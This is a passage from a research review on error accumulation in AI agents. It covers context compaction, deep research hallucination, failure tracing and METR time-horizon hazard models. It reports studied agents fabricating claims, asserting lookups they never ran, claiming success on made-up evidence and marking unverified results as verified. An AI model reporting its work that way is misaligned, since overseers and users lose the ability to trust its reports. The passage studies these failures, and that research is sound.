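Damage accumulated, but more slowly over time. GPT-5.4 lost 20.6 points in the first five round trips and 7.9 in the next five. If every round trip had removed the same share of the remaining score as the first, its score after ten would have been about 56. In a longer test of 50 round trips, GPT-5.4's average loss per round trip was about 2.7 points over the first ten and less than 0.4 over the last 40. Its score ended at 58.7 and was still falling.

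The smooth averages hide sudden failures. Around 80% or more of the damage came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points, while many other round trips did almost no damage. GPT-5.4 had such a failure in 14% of documents on the first round trip. Among documents that had not yet had one, the rate calculated from the published totals falls to about 5% per round trip from the sixth onwards. The model began every edit in a fresh session with no memory of previous ones, so practice is unlikely to explain the drop. Easily damaged documents probably failed early and left the sturdier ones behind, a sorting effect that also complicates curves of success against task length. The edits also repeated, so fewer of them were new in later rounds.

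Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, and report that the harm from longer documents "snowballs" over the interaction. For GPT-5.4, every extra 1,000 tokens of text lowered the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The penalty was about five times as large after ten times as many round trips, so the average penalty per round trip shrank. The total damage still grows, which is what matters to somebody who gets the file back, but these results give no sign that one corrupted passage makes the next more likely.

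Results also varied widely by field. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly through ten round trips, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code made their results slightly worse. Models had improved quickly, however. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after ten round trips, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5.

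### When a summary replaces the history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long agent run approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the history and then continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later summary is built on the previous one and can only discard more. The agent also has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need.

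Summaries lose exact details first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that records a cancer drug as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how strongly it acts on each. Exceptions to general rules and unusual cases are just as easy to lose.

Summaries can introduce errors as well as omit facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found entries in summaries written for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna that neither the agent's observations nor the previous summary supported. One reason may be that summarising prompts often require more than a record. Of 29 such prompts collected from widely used agent systems, 21 also required decisions or next steps, so the model has to reassess where the task stands. The count of unsupported entries would miss errors copied from the previous summary, because that summary counts as support.

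Missing facts may not account for all the harm from summaries. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stopped agents at the same decision and compared what they did next when given a summary with what they did when given the full history. The results suggest that an agent working from a summary can lose its place in the task even when the summary contains the relevant facts, but the experiments don't fully separate this effect from that of missing facts.

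It is less clear for summaries than for translated or edited text whether the loss per round rises over a long run. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake influences which memories the agent retrieves for the next summary. It predicts no such growth if the software keeps the original records and the agent can retrieve them. The standard tests of agent memory measure whether a model can recall something once, and don't track the same facts through many rounds of summarising.

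Some loss is unavoidable if the summary has a fixed size. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses the example of an agent that records coin tosses. Each toss is independent of the rest, so a fixed-size summary cannot represent a growing list of them exactly. Once the summary is full, adding a new result means losing an old one, and the agent will eventually be unable to answer a question about a particular toss. The paper also finds that agents can still complete many long tasks without their full history in view. The software can store the complete record outside the model's context and let the agent look up old results when it needs them, although finding the right entry in a very long record is itself difficult.

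## How false beliefs travel through agent runs

In the experiments on running totals and rewritten conversations, researchers chose which mistakes a model would read. In ordinary agent runs, the agent makes its own mistakes, and researchers have to trace the damage back to the step that introduced the error. A false belief here is a wrong statement or assumption that the agent's later steps rely on.

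### Many unsupported claims, few actions built on them

To answer a question, a deep research agent goes through several rounds of planning a search, reading the results and taking notes before it writes a report. Most tests check only the report, but Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, also checked the plans and notes. They ran six agents on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions that they released in January 2026 and have since revised.

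Their software splits the plans into single actions and the notes and report into single claims. To check a claim, it cuts the retrieved pages into passages of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant. If a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another is more than 99% confident that the passages support the claim, the software accepts it. Otherwise, a language model decides. For a cited claim in the report, the software checks only the cited pages at first. If they don't support the claim but another retrieved page does, it labels the claim misattributed. If no retrieved page supports the claim, it labels the claim a fabrication. A claim in the working notes can also pass if it follows from earlier supported claims.

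For each action, a language model receives the user's question, the earlier actions and relevant earlier findings. It checks whether the action misreads the question and whether the action builds on an earlier false claim. Zhan and colleagues call the second error propagation.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Actions built on earlier false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
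| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Plans not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

A fabricated claim may still be true, since a model can state a correct fact from memory that none of the retrieved pages contains.

The first column is a share of claims, while the last is a share of actions. The 20 other runs that people checked for Zhan and colleagues averaged 286 claims and 155 actions each. At the rates in the table, a run of that size would contain 28 to 43 fabricated claims but at most about three actions based on false claims.

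A few such actions can still do a lot of damage. A single search for the wrong person can decide what the rest of the report is about. If 1% of actions rest on a false claim and those actions are scattered at random, 79% of runs with 155 actions contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so fewer runs would contain one. The propagation rate also counts only actions, so it stays the same if one false note leads to another and no search follows from either.

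Even so, the low rate is evidence that false claims don't routinely cause more errors. Most fabricated claims did not influence any later action, although those in the final report could not have, because no search came after them.

The rate is also close to the limit of what the method can measure. Two annotators checked the software's labels in three rounds, and Zhan and colleagues revised its instructions as they went. In the last round, the annotators still found minor discrepancies in about 4% of the items. If the software wrongly labelled one action in a hundred as propagation, that error alone would produce a rate as high as most of those in the table.

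For the three agents that showed enough of their intermediate work, Zhan and colleagues linked each error to any earlier error that implied it or that it built on. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. The researchers interpret this as early errors cascading through the later stages. Salesforce's agent made fewer such errors early on, and more than 40% of its errors came late.

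Chance could produce much of that early concentration. If two errors fall at random places in a run, there is a 56% chance, or 1 − (2/3)², that the earlier one lies in the first third. The links are also uncertain, because a claim that only repeats an earlier one is still implied by it. Nobody removed an early error to see whether the later ones disappeared.

Both rates come from questions chosen to provoke errors. Zhan and colleagues ran two other agents on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 with the highest hallucination scores. They made the remaining 25 by changing a detail in an answerable question so that it no longer had an answer. Agents probably fabricate less on everyday questions. It is harder to guess how propagation would change, because propagation was only one of four parts of the selection score, and its small values would have had little influence on which questions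 were kept.

The agents also drew heavily on pages they had retrieved early and much less on later ones, even when the later pages were more relevant. They tended to overlook information that few passages contained. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. An early false belief might therefore survive, because a single page that turned up late and contradicted it would have both disadvantages.

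### The agent that renamed its account

In the run described at the start, an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent a question meant for Alex to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The run shows how little has to go wrong for a false belief to persist. It comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in an imaginary software company. Agents work through 175 tasks using the company's code repository, shared files and chat system. Another language model plays the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a set of projects, and some tasks require information that only a colleague can give.

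Wang and colleagues traced this run step by step. The agent was supposed to copy the repository and start a server once Alex had told it where the repository was. It was logged into the chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up in the directory, it opened the user management page and changed its own name.

Evidence of the mistake appeared twice in what the agent saw, but the agent did not react. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Everything that decided the outcome happened in roughly the first 17 of the agent's 98 actions, before the waiting began.

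The number of errors in the run depends on what one counts. The agent took two wrong actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, and formed one false belief, that Alex had the question. Its later reports that no reply had come were accurate. Someone checking each claim could pass nearly all of these reports, while someone counting the steps that depended on the false belief would include all 81 turns. The agent kept acting on a belief that had been false since the message went out, and neither count is evidence that it got worse at its work as the run went on.

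### Tracing 95 failures to their origin

Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of tracing to 95 failed runs from two public collections, none from TheAgentCompany. In every run, several agents worked as a team. In Magentic-One, for example, a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. For each run, the researchers recorded an origin, which is the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, and a symptom, which is the step where the agents deliver the bad result or the run ends.

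The most common origin, in 42% of the runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26% an agent asserted something it had never observed, such as the result of a lookup it had not performed. In 11% an agent misread or dropped something in its input. False beliefs also arose in communication between agents. In ten runs, a manager garbled the task or substituted a different one when passing it to its team, so the agents who answered never saw the real question.

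A fault typically passed through five recorded links before it surfaced. In a common path, a false belief went from one agent's notes into a message to a second agent, and then into an action. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to get from origin to symptom, compared with five for fabrications. An agent that made up a fact usually reported it within a few turns.

In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median origin was 0.18 of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 0.67 of the run. Most of these runs were short, so these fractions represent small numbers of steps. Half of the 59 runs by CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a team of experts, had nine steps or fewer, and 0.18 of the way through a nine-step run is the second step.

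The definition also makes the origin appear earlier. If a run contains two independent faults at random places, the earlier one falls at a median of 0.29 of the way through the run, and with three faults the first falls at 0.21. Since the study recorded a second independent fault in only 34 of the 95 runs, this probably explains some of the early onset but not all of it. Human labels also suggest that the definition places the origin early. In the larger collection, people had labelled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The origin was the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37, usually by about three steps, and later in 11. When it was earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan or the fact sheet, and the agent acted on it at the decisive step.

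### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the false belief or wrong action before the failure. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the fault first appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of the 68 runs and left it unused in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

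An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. In a typical case, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the old plan, so it returned to the same loop in another form.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how likely an agent is to correct itself. Runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and fixed the mistake would often have succeeded, which would have kept them out of the sample. The definition also nearly guarantees the finding that no response removed the wrong state, because a fault that the agents fully repaired could not have led to the failure. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. When the origin came later than the step people had labelled decisive, the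 agents had usually repaired the labelled error and then failed because of a different one.

A separate instance of Claude read and labeled each run according to a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well people would agree with its labels. In 59% of the 88 runs, the step Claude labeled as the origin was within one step of the one humans had labeled as decisive. Some failures also had a cause outside the agents. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

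### Coding runs that failed and coding runs that succeeded

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, by a different team from the designers of BAFE, and it includes successful runs as well as failed ones. It examined 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands. The runs came from seven models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each combined with three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and people reviewed the runs and made the final decision on every label.

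For each of the 1,184 failures, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never got back on course (the lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. These occurred at median steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The early onset that Wang and colleagues found therefore also appears in single-agent coding work. The median window for recovery, from decisive error to lock-in, was one step, much shorter than the five steps between the two medians. The window was zero steps in 39% of the failures and more than ten in 20%.

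In one of their examples, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent took the lack of output as a sign of success. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. For 16 steps nothing went visibly wrong, because each command did what the agent intended. At step 23, the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

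Zhao and colleagues place the lock-in at step 6. They point out that this label describes what happened and doesn't mean that recovery was impossible. An agent that understood the message at step 23 might still have moved the finished pages.

Unverified assumptions like this one were the most common kind of decisive error, at 30.7%. Another 24.0% came from a lack of knowledge about the tools or subject, and 14.9% from ignoring a stated requirement. An agent's own checks can also miss a false belief. In another run, an agent that had to create a shared folder put `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, in front of its command. The command failed because `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, so it built the folder somewhere else and set the access rules there. It then checked the rules on this wrong folder and found them in place.

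Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Adding these to the failed runs gives about 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27% succeeded. That is close to the 30.5% of runs that solved the task despite a first mistake in the data of Rahman and colleagues. An early error is therefore a bad sign, but agents sometimes recover, and looking only at failed runs makes failure seem inevitable.

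The same comparison shows that studying only failed runs would exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence of errors. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Among runs with a signal, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successes but only 37% of the failures, or about 56% overall.

The contrast between 92% and 37% probably overstates how much responding helps. In failed runs, a response counted only if it came before the lock-in, while successful runs had no lock-in, so the agent had more time to respond. The comparison also doesn't show that responding caused the success, since some errors are easier to understand than others.

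Few agents stopped after lock-in. In 24% of the failures, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these attempts used 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In another 15%, it mostly repeated the same approach. This resembles the replanning that Wang and colleagues describe, where the agents changed their actions but kept the belief. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took a median of 12.

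False claims could also result from a failure that was already under way. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and in 84% of those runs it began doing so at or after the lock-in. An unsupported statement near the end of a run can therefore be a symptom of an earlier failure, and counting it as an independent mistake would exaggerate the rise in the agent's error rate.

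### Runs that drift apart late

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), a study of tool use, reaches a different conclusion about timing. Lee argues that failure builds up gradually and that no single early mistake decides it. Lee used runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. In 515 model-task combinations, the model succeeded on some tries and failed on others. Comparing runs within each combination holds task difficulty and model ability fixed, which neither of the other two studies does.

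Lee first worked out which tools more than half of the successful runs on a task had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. The score for a run is the number of tools it shares with this usual set, divided by the number of tools in either. If the usual set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus two others, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The table shows how far the successful runs were ahead of the failed ones at different points:

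| Share of the run completed | Lead of successful runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The lead first becomes statistically significant at the 75% mark, and Lee takes this to rule out early branching. Runs that left the usual set early were also no more likely to fail than runs that left it late. However, the estimates of the lead at 25%, 50% and 75% are nearly the same. The clearest change comes in the final quarter.

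The score measures which tools an agent used, not what it believed. An agent that builds a website in the wrong folder uses the same tools as one that builds it in the right folder, until the error shows up and the agent starts looking for the cause. A run can therefore have a decisive error at step 2 and a visible difference in tools near the end. The two studies also cover different failures. Lee left out every combination in which a model failed all three times, about 65% of the total. If a model misreads a task the same way on every attempt, those runs are left out.

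Lee also found that departures cluster. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, against a base rate of 18.1%. Lee calls this self-reinforcing drift, but the effect is too short-lived to make a run drift steadily further off course. If only the previous call matters, the share of unusual calls rises from 18.1% to about 23% within three calls and stays there. The clustering was almost as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points). Some of it would occur without any error, because an agent often needs several calls to finish using an unusual tool.

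Lee argues that the link between tool use and success is causal because only chance separates two runs of the same model on the same task. But chance may act through something the score doesn't capture, as Lee partly concedes. For example, if an agent wrongly comes to believe a file is missing, that belief will cause it both to use other tools and to fail.

### One belief carried forward, or many errors added up

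Whole-task failures seem to come more from one false belief carried forward than from a steady build-up of separate mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 runs and found that agents kept a wrong state and reused it in 74 of them. A second, independent fault by an agent contributed to the failure in 26 runs, and a fault in the surrounding software did so in eight more. One error influenced several later events in only 23 runs. So a fault usually led to failure through a single chain of events, rather than by causing more and more errors, as the word "snowballing" suggests. The method makes this result somewhat more likely, because it involves identifying one main chain of events in each run.

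Errors in research reports tend to be separate from one another. If an agent makes 286 claims and fabricates 10% to 15% of them, the report contains dozens of errors, but few of them change what the agent does next. Whether errors accumulate therefore depends partly on whether the user needs a correct final state or a report in which every sentence is true.

Much longer runs might behave differently, because they give an agent more chances both to pick up a false belief and to discover it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent manages a simulated vending business in runs of more than 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. *Vending-Bench* reports that every model tested had runs that derailed after the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got caught in a loop. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context filling up, so a lack of space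 probably doesn't explain them. A misread schedule would be one false belief carried forward, while forgotten orders could be separate errors. Knowing that a run derailed doesn't show which of these patterns came first.

To test this directly, researchers could copy a failed run up to just after the false belief enters, correct only that belief, and let the copy continue. If the belief caused the failures, the corrected copies should succeed about as often as runs that never contained it. Many would still fail if separate errors were building up. None of these studies ran such a test, and their timelines are based on judgements about finished runs.

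## What task length reveals about failure rates

Reading finished runs step by step is slow and takes a lot of judgement. Another line of research uses only two facts about each run, whether it succeeded and how long the task takes a person. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the shape of this decline might show whether their hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. Most of the data come from METR, a research nonprofit.

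### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed describing an agent by the length of task it can complete. METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts, usually about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successes after one hour and four hours, for example, give a human time of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in its second data release and used an expert's value for those.

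The agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and software scores the result. Each run has a limit on time and tokens, so an agent can fail by running out of either as well as by making a mistake. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b).

Here t is the human time for the task, T is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Doubling the task length divides the odds of success by 2^b. If T is one hour and b is 0.8, the odds of success are even for a one-hour task and 1 to 1.74 for a two-hour task, a success rate of 36%.

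A time horizon of two hours refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. "Per hour" in the hazard rates below therefore means per hour of human working time.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. It was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved most of the tasks and few were long enough to test it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

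METR's next set of tests, published on 20 November 2026, includes tasks that would take people far longer and others with no clear right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's own account of these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

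The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. In a research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

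### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord suggested in the 2025 half-life essay that a constant hazard could explain METR's original results. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its 50% time horizon would be that half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T).

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This applies the independent-step formula from earlier to minutes of human work instead of tokens. The steps can differ in length, so a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or one 20-minute task followed by 40 one-minute tasks.

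The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

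People fit the constant-hazard model less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. They may be better at repairing mistakes. But the human curve also pools people of different ability, which alone would make it fall more slowly.

### Ord's change of mind

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape c:

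P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^c).

If c is 1, the hazard is constant. If c is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if c is above 1, it rises. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

With a shape of 0.6, the agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks has a success rate of 0.5^(2^0.6), or 35%, at two hours. The same calculation gives 20% at four hours. The table compares curves that all pass through 50% at one hour. Its last column gives the task length at which the agent or person would succeed 99% of the time.

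| Curve | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 (AI agents) | 74% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 (people) | 66% | 41% | 31% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |
| Log-logistic, b = 0.8 | 75% | 36% | 25% | 16% | 12 seconds |

A lower shape parameter means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The absurd 99% horizons show how far the curves extrapolate beyond what METR has measured.

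Ord pointed out that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have been decisive. More persuasively, every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. Newer models had a lower hazard at all task lengths, but their shape parameter had hardly changed.

Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon. A shape closer to the human one would have fully explained this, but the model's estimated shape was much like that of other agents. Ord suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy to settle the question.

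### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR compares results on one-hour tasks with results on different tasks that take two hours, rather than tracking an agent through the first and second hours of the same task. A mix of easy and hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve, as explained at the start, and can also produce a Weibull shape parameter well below 1.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour. The success rate on one-hour tasks is the average of e^(−0.1) and e^(−2), or 90% and 14%, which is 52%. On two-hour tasks it is the average of e^(−0.2) and e^(−4), or 82% and 2%, which is 42%. If this curve described one agent's progress over time, 52% of runs would survive the first hour and about 80% of those (42/52) would survive the second.

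A Weibull curve through the two success rates would have a shape parameter of 0.41, lower than the typical estimate for real agents, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao, whose November 2026 paper on hazards within tasks was mentioned at the start, simulated a different mixture of constant hazards and got a fitted shape of 0.53.

METR's tasks differ a great deal. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each one, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Zhao also cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data, which found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

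Ord's revised curve may predict success well on a similar mix of tasks, whatever the reason for the flattening. But the reason matters to someone deciding whether an agent deserves more trust after six hours without a mistake than it did at the start.

### Why the curve can't show the hazard within a task

To show how much the curve leaves open, Zhao gives every task its own difficulty, Z, and writes an agent's chance of completing it as

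p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here s is a constant that sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. METR's success curve is the average of p over tasks of each length.

Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve, so k, the shape of the hazard within tasks, can be higher than the curve suggests but not lower. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope b can result from any k that is at least b. If b is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2), and the curve would be the same. Likewise, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard could still be rising.

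The curve determines the direction only if b is above 1, because k must then also be above 1. On a log-logistic curve, b is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that ratio, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Zhao's best estimates of b from the first of METR's two public data releases were 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, but Zhao gives no margins of error.

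### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which provides information that is lost in the average success rate. If we again assume that every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task that is equally hard per hour. The share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should therefore equal the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both are 42%.

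If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so one two-hour run is more likely to succeed than two one-hour runs are to both succeed. If the hazard rises, the opposite is true.

In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. If one run of a task succeeds with probability p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k). The next table applies this to three hazards that produce the same curve, with b = 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour.

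| Hazard within tasks | k | Both runs succeed on a one-hour task | One run succeeds equally often at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% | 2.4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 43% | 1.4 hours |

The test is therefore whether the length in the last column is more or less than double. Zhao shows that this comparison gives evidence about whether the hazard rises or falls, even if the hazard doesn't follow the formula with k. A ratio below 2 is evidence against an average hazard that stays constant or falls throughout, but it doesn't prove that the hazard rises at every point in a task.

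### What METR's data show

Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public data releases. The first has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the second has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

In every version of the main analysis, no model in either release had a 95% interval that included only falling hazards. Many of the intervals were wide enough to include both falling and rising hazards, so these results do not rule out a falling hazard.

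The first release pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, two GPT-5 runs both succeeded about as often as a single run did on tasks 1.23 times as long. The 95% interval for this ratio is 1.09 to 1.45, well below the 2 expected under a constant hazard. The best estimates for the five models ranged from 1.18 to 1.35, and none of the intervals reached 2.

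The results from the second release are less consistent. The table shows how many of the strongest models with enough data for each analysis had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

| Runs and tasks compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All suitable tasks and pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
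| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows contain fewer tasks, so their intervals should be wider, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models in the second release, including weaker ones, the median ratio was 1.58 for all tasks, 1.72 for timed tasks and 1.97 for tasks with estimated times, though the last figure covers 13 models instead of 20. The median for tasks with estimated times is almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts.

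Zhao could not identify the reason. One possible explanation is that the mix of the two kinds of task changes with length. Cotra notes that long tasks more often have estimated times, so the combined curve may partly reflect that change.

A separate calculation, which Zhao attributes to Merlet Echavarría (2026), supports the same conclusion as the first release. It estimates the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon in the first release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Because the calculation uses the same runs, it adds little independent support.

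### What the repeated-run test assumes

The test needs independent runs. If a server fault makes several simultaneous runs fail together, the hazard will seem to rise. Comparing runs that started at different times removes this problem unless the fault lasts for weeks. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement between simultaneous runs, but the check was weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it gave a positive result only 5% to 13% of the time.

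The choice of tasks must not depend on the results either. In one of Zhao's examples, dropping tasks that seem uninformative because every model or no model solves them makes a constant hazard look like a falling one, with a ratio of 3.2 instead of 2. Task difficulty must also vary by the same amount at every length. If short tasks are all similarly difficult while long ones range from routine to nearly impossible, the ratio no longer has a simple meaning.

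Errors in the human times could work in the opposite direction. Random errors in these times usually flatten the success curve, so the same drop in success spans a wider range of task lengths. This raises the ratio and hides a rising hazard. With this kind of error, the evidence for a rising hazard in the strongest models is, if anything, understated. But an expert's estimate can be wrong in other ways, some of which leave the ratio unchanged.

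Finally, Zhao had to assume that the success curve is log-logistic, because a more flexible analysis produced intervals too wide to be useful. The main results also come from separate intervals for each model, which Zhao did not adjust for the number calculated.

### A long task as a short one continued

All the arguments so far about the hazard within a task, including Ord's and Zhao's, also assume that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. METR's data can't test this assumption because they don't include any task at two different lengths.

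There is good reason to doubt that comparing tasks of different lengths shows whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. One programming task may take people 20 minutes because they have to edit many similar files, and another may take eight hours because the bug is hard to understand. The longer task may be harder from the first minute. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need, the agent's risk of failure will seem to rise during a task, even if it is the same at the start as at the end.

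METR's choice of tasks makes the assumption even less plausible. It does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the work could easily be divided among many people. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones. This choice is sensible for measuring what agents can do, but it excludes series of similar problems, the case in which a long task would behave like a short one continued.

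Nguyen and Fithian provide evidence that a task can take humans much longer without being much harder for AI. They replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, fitted to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

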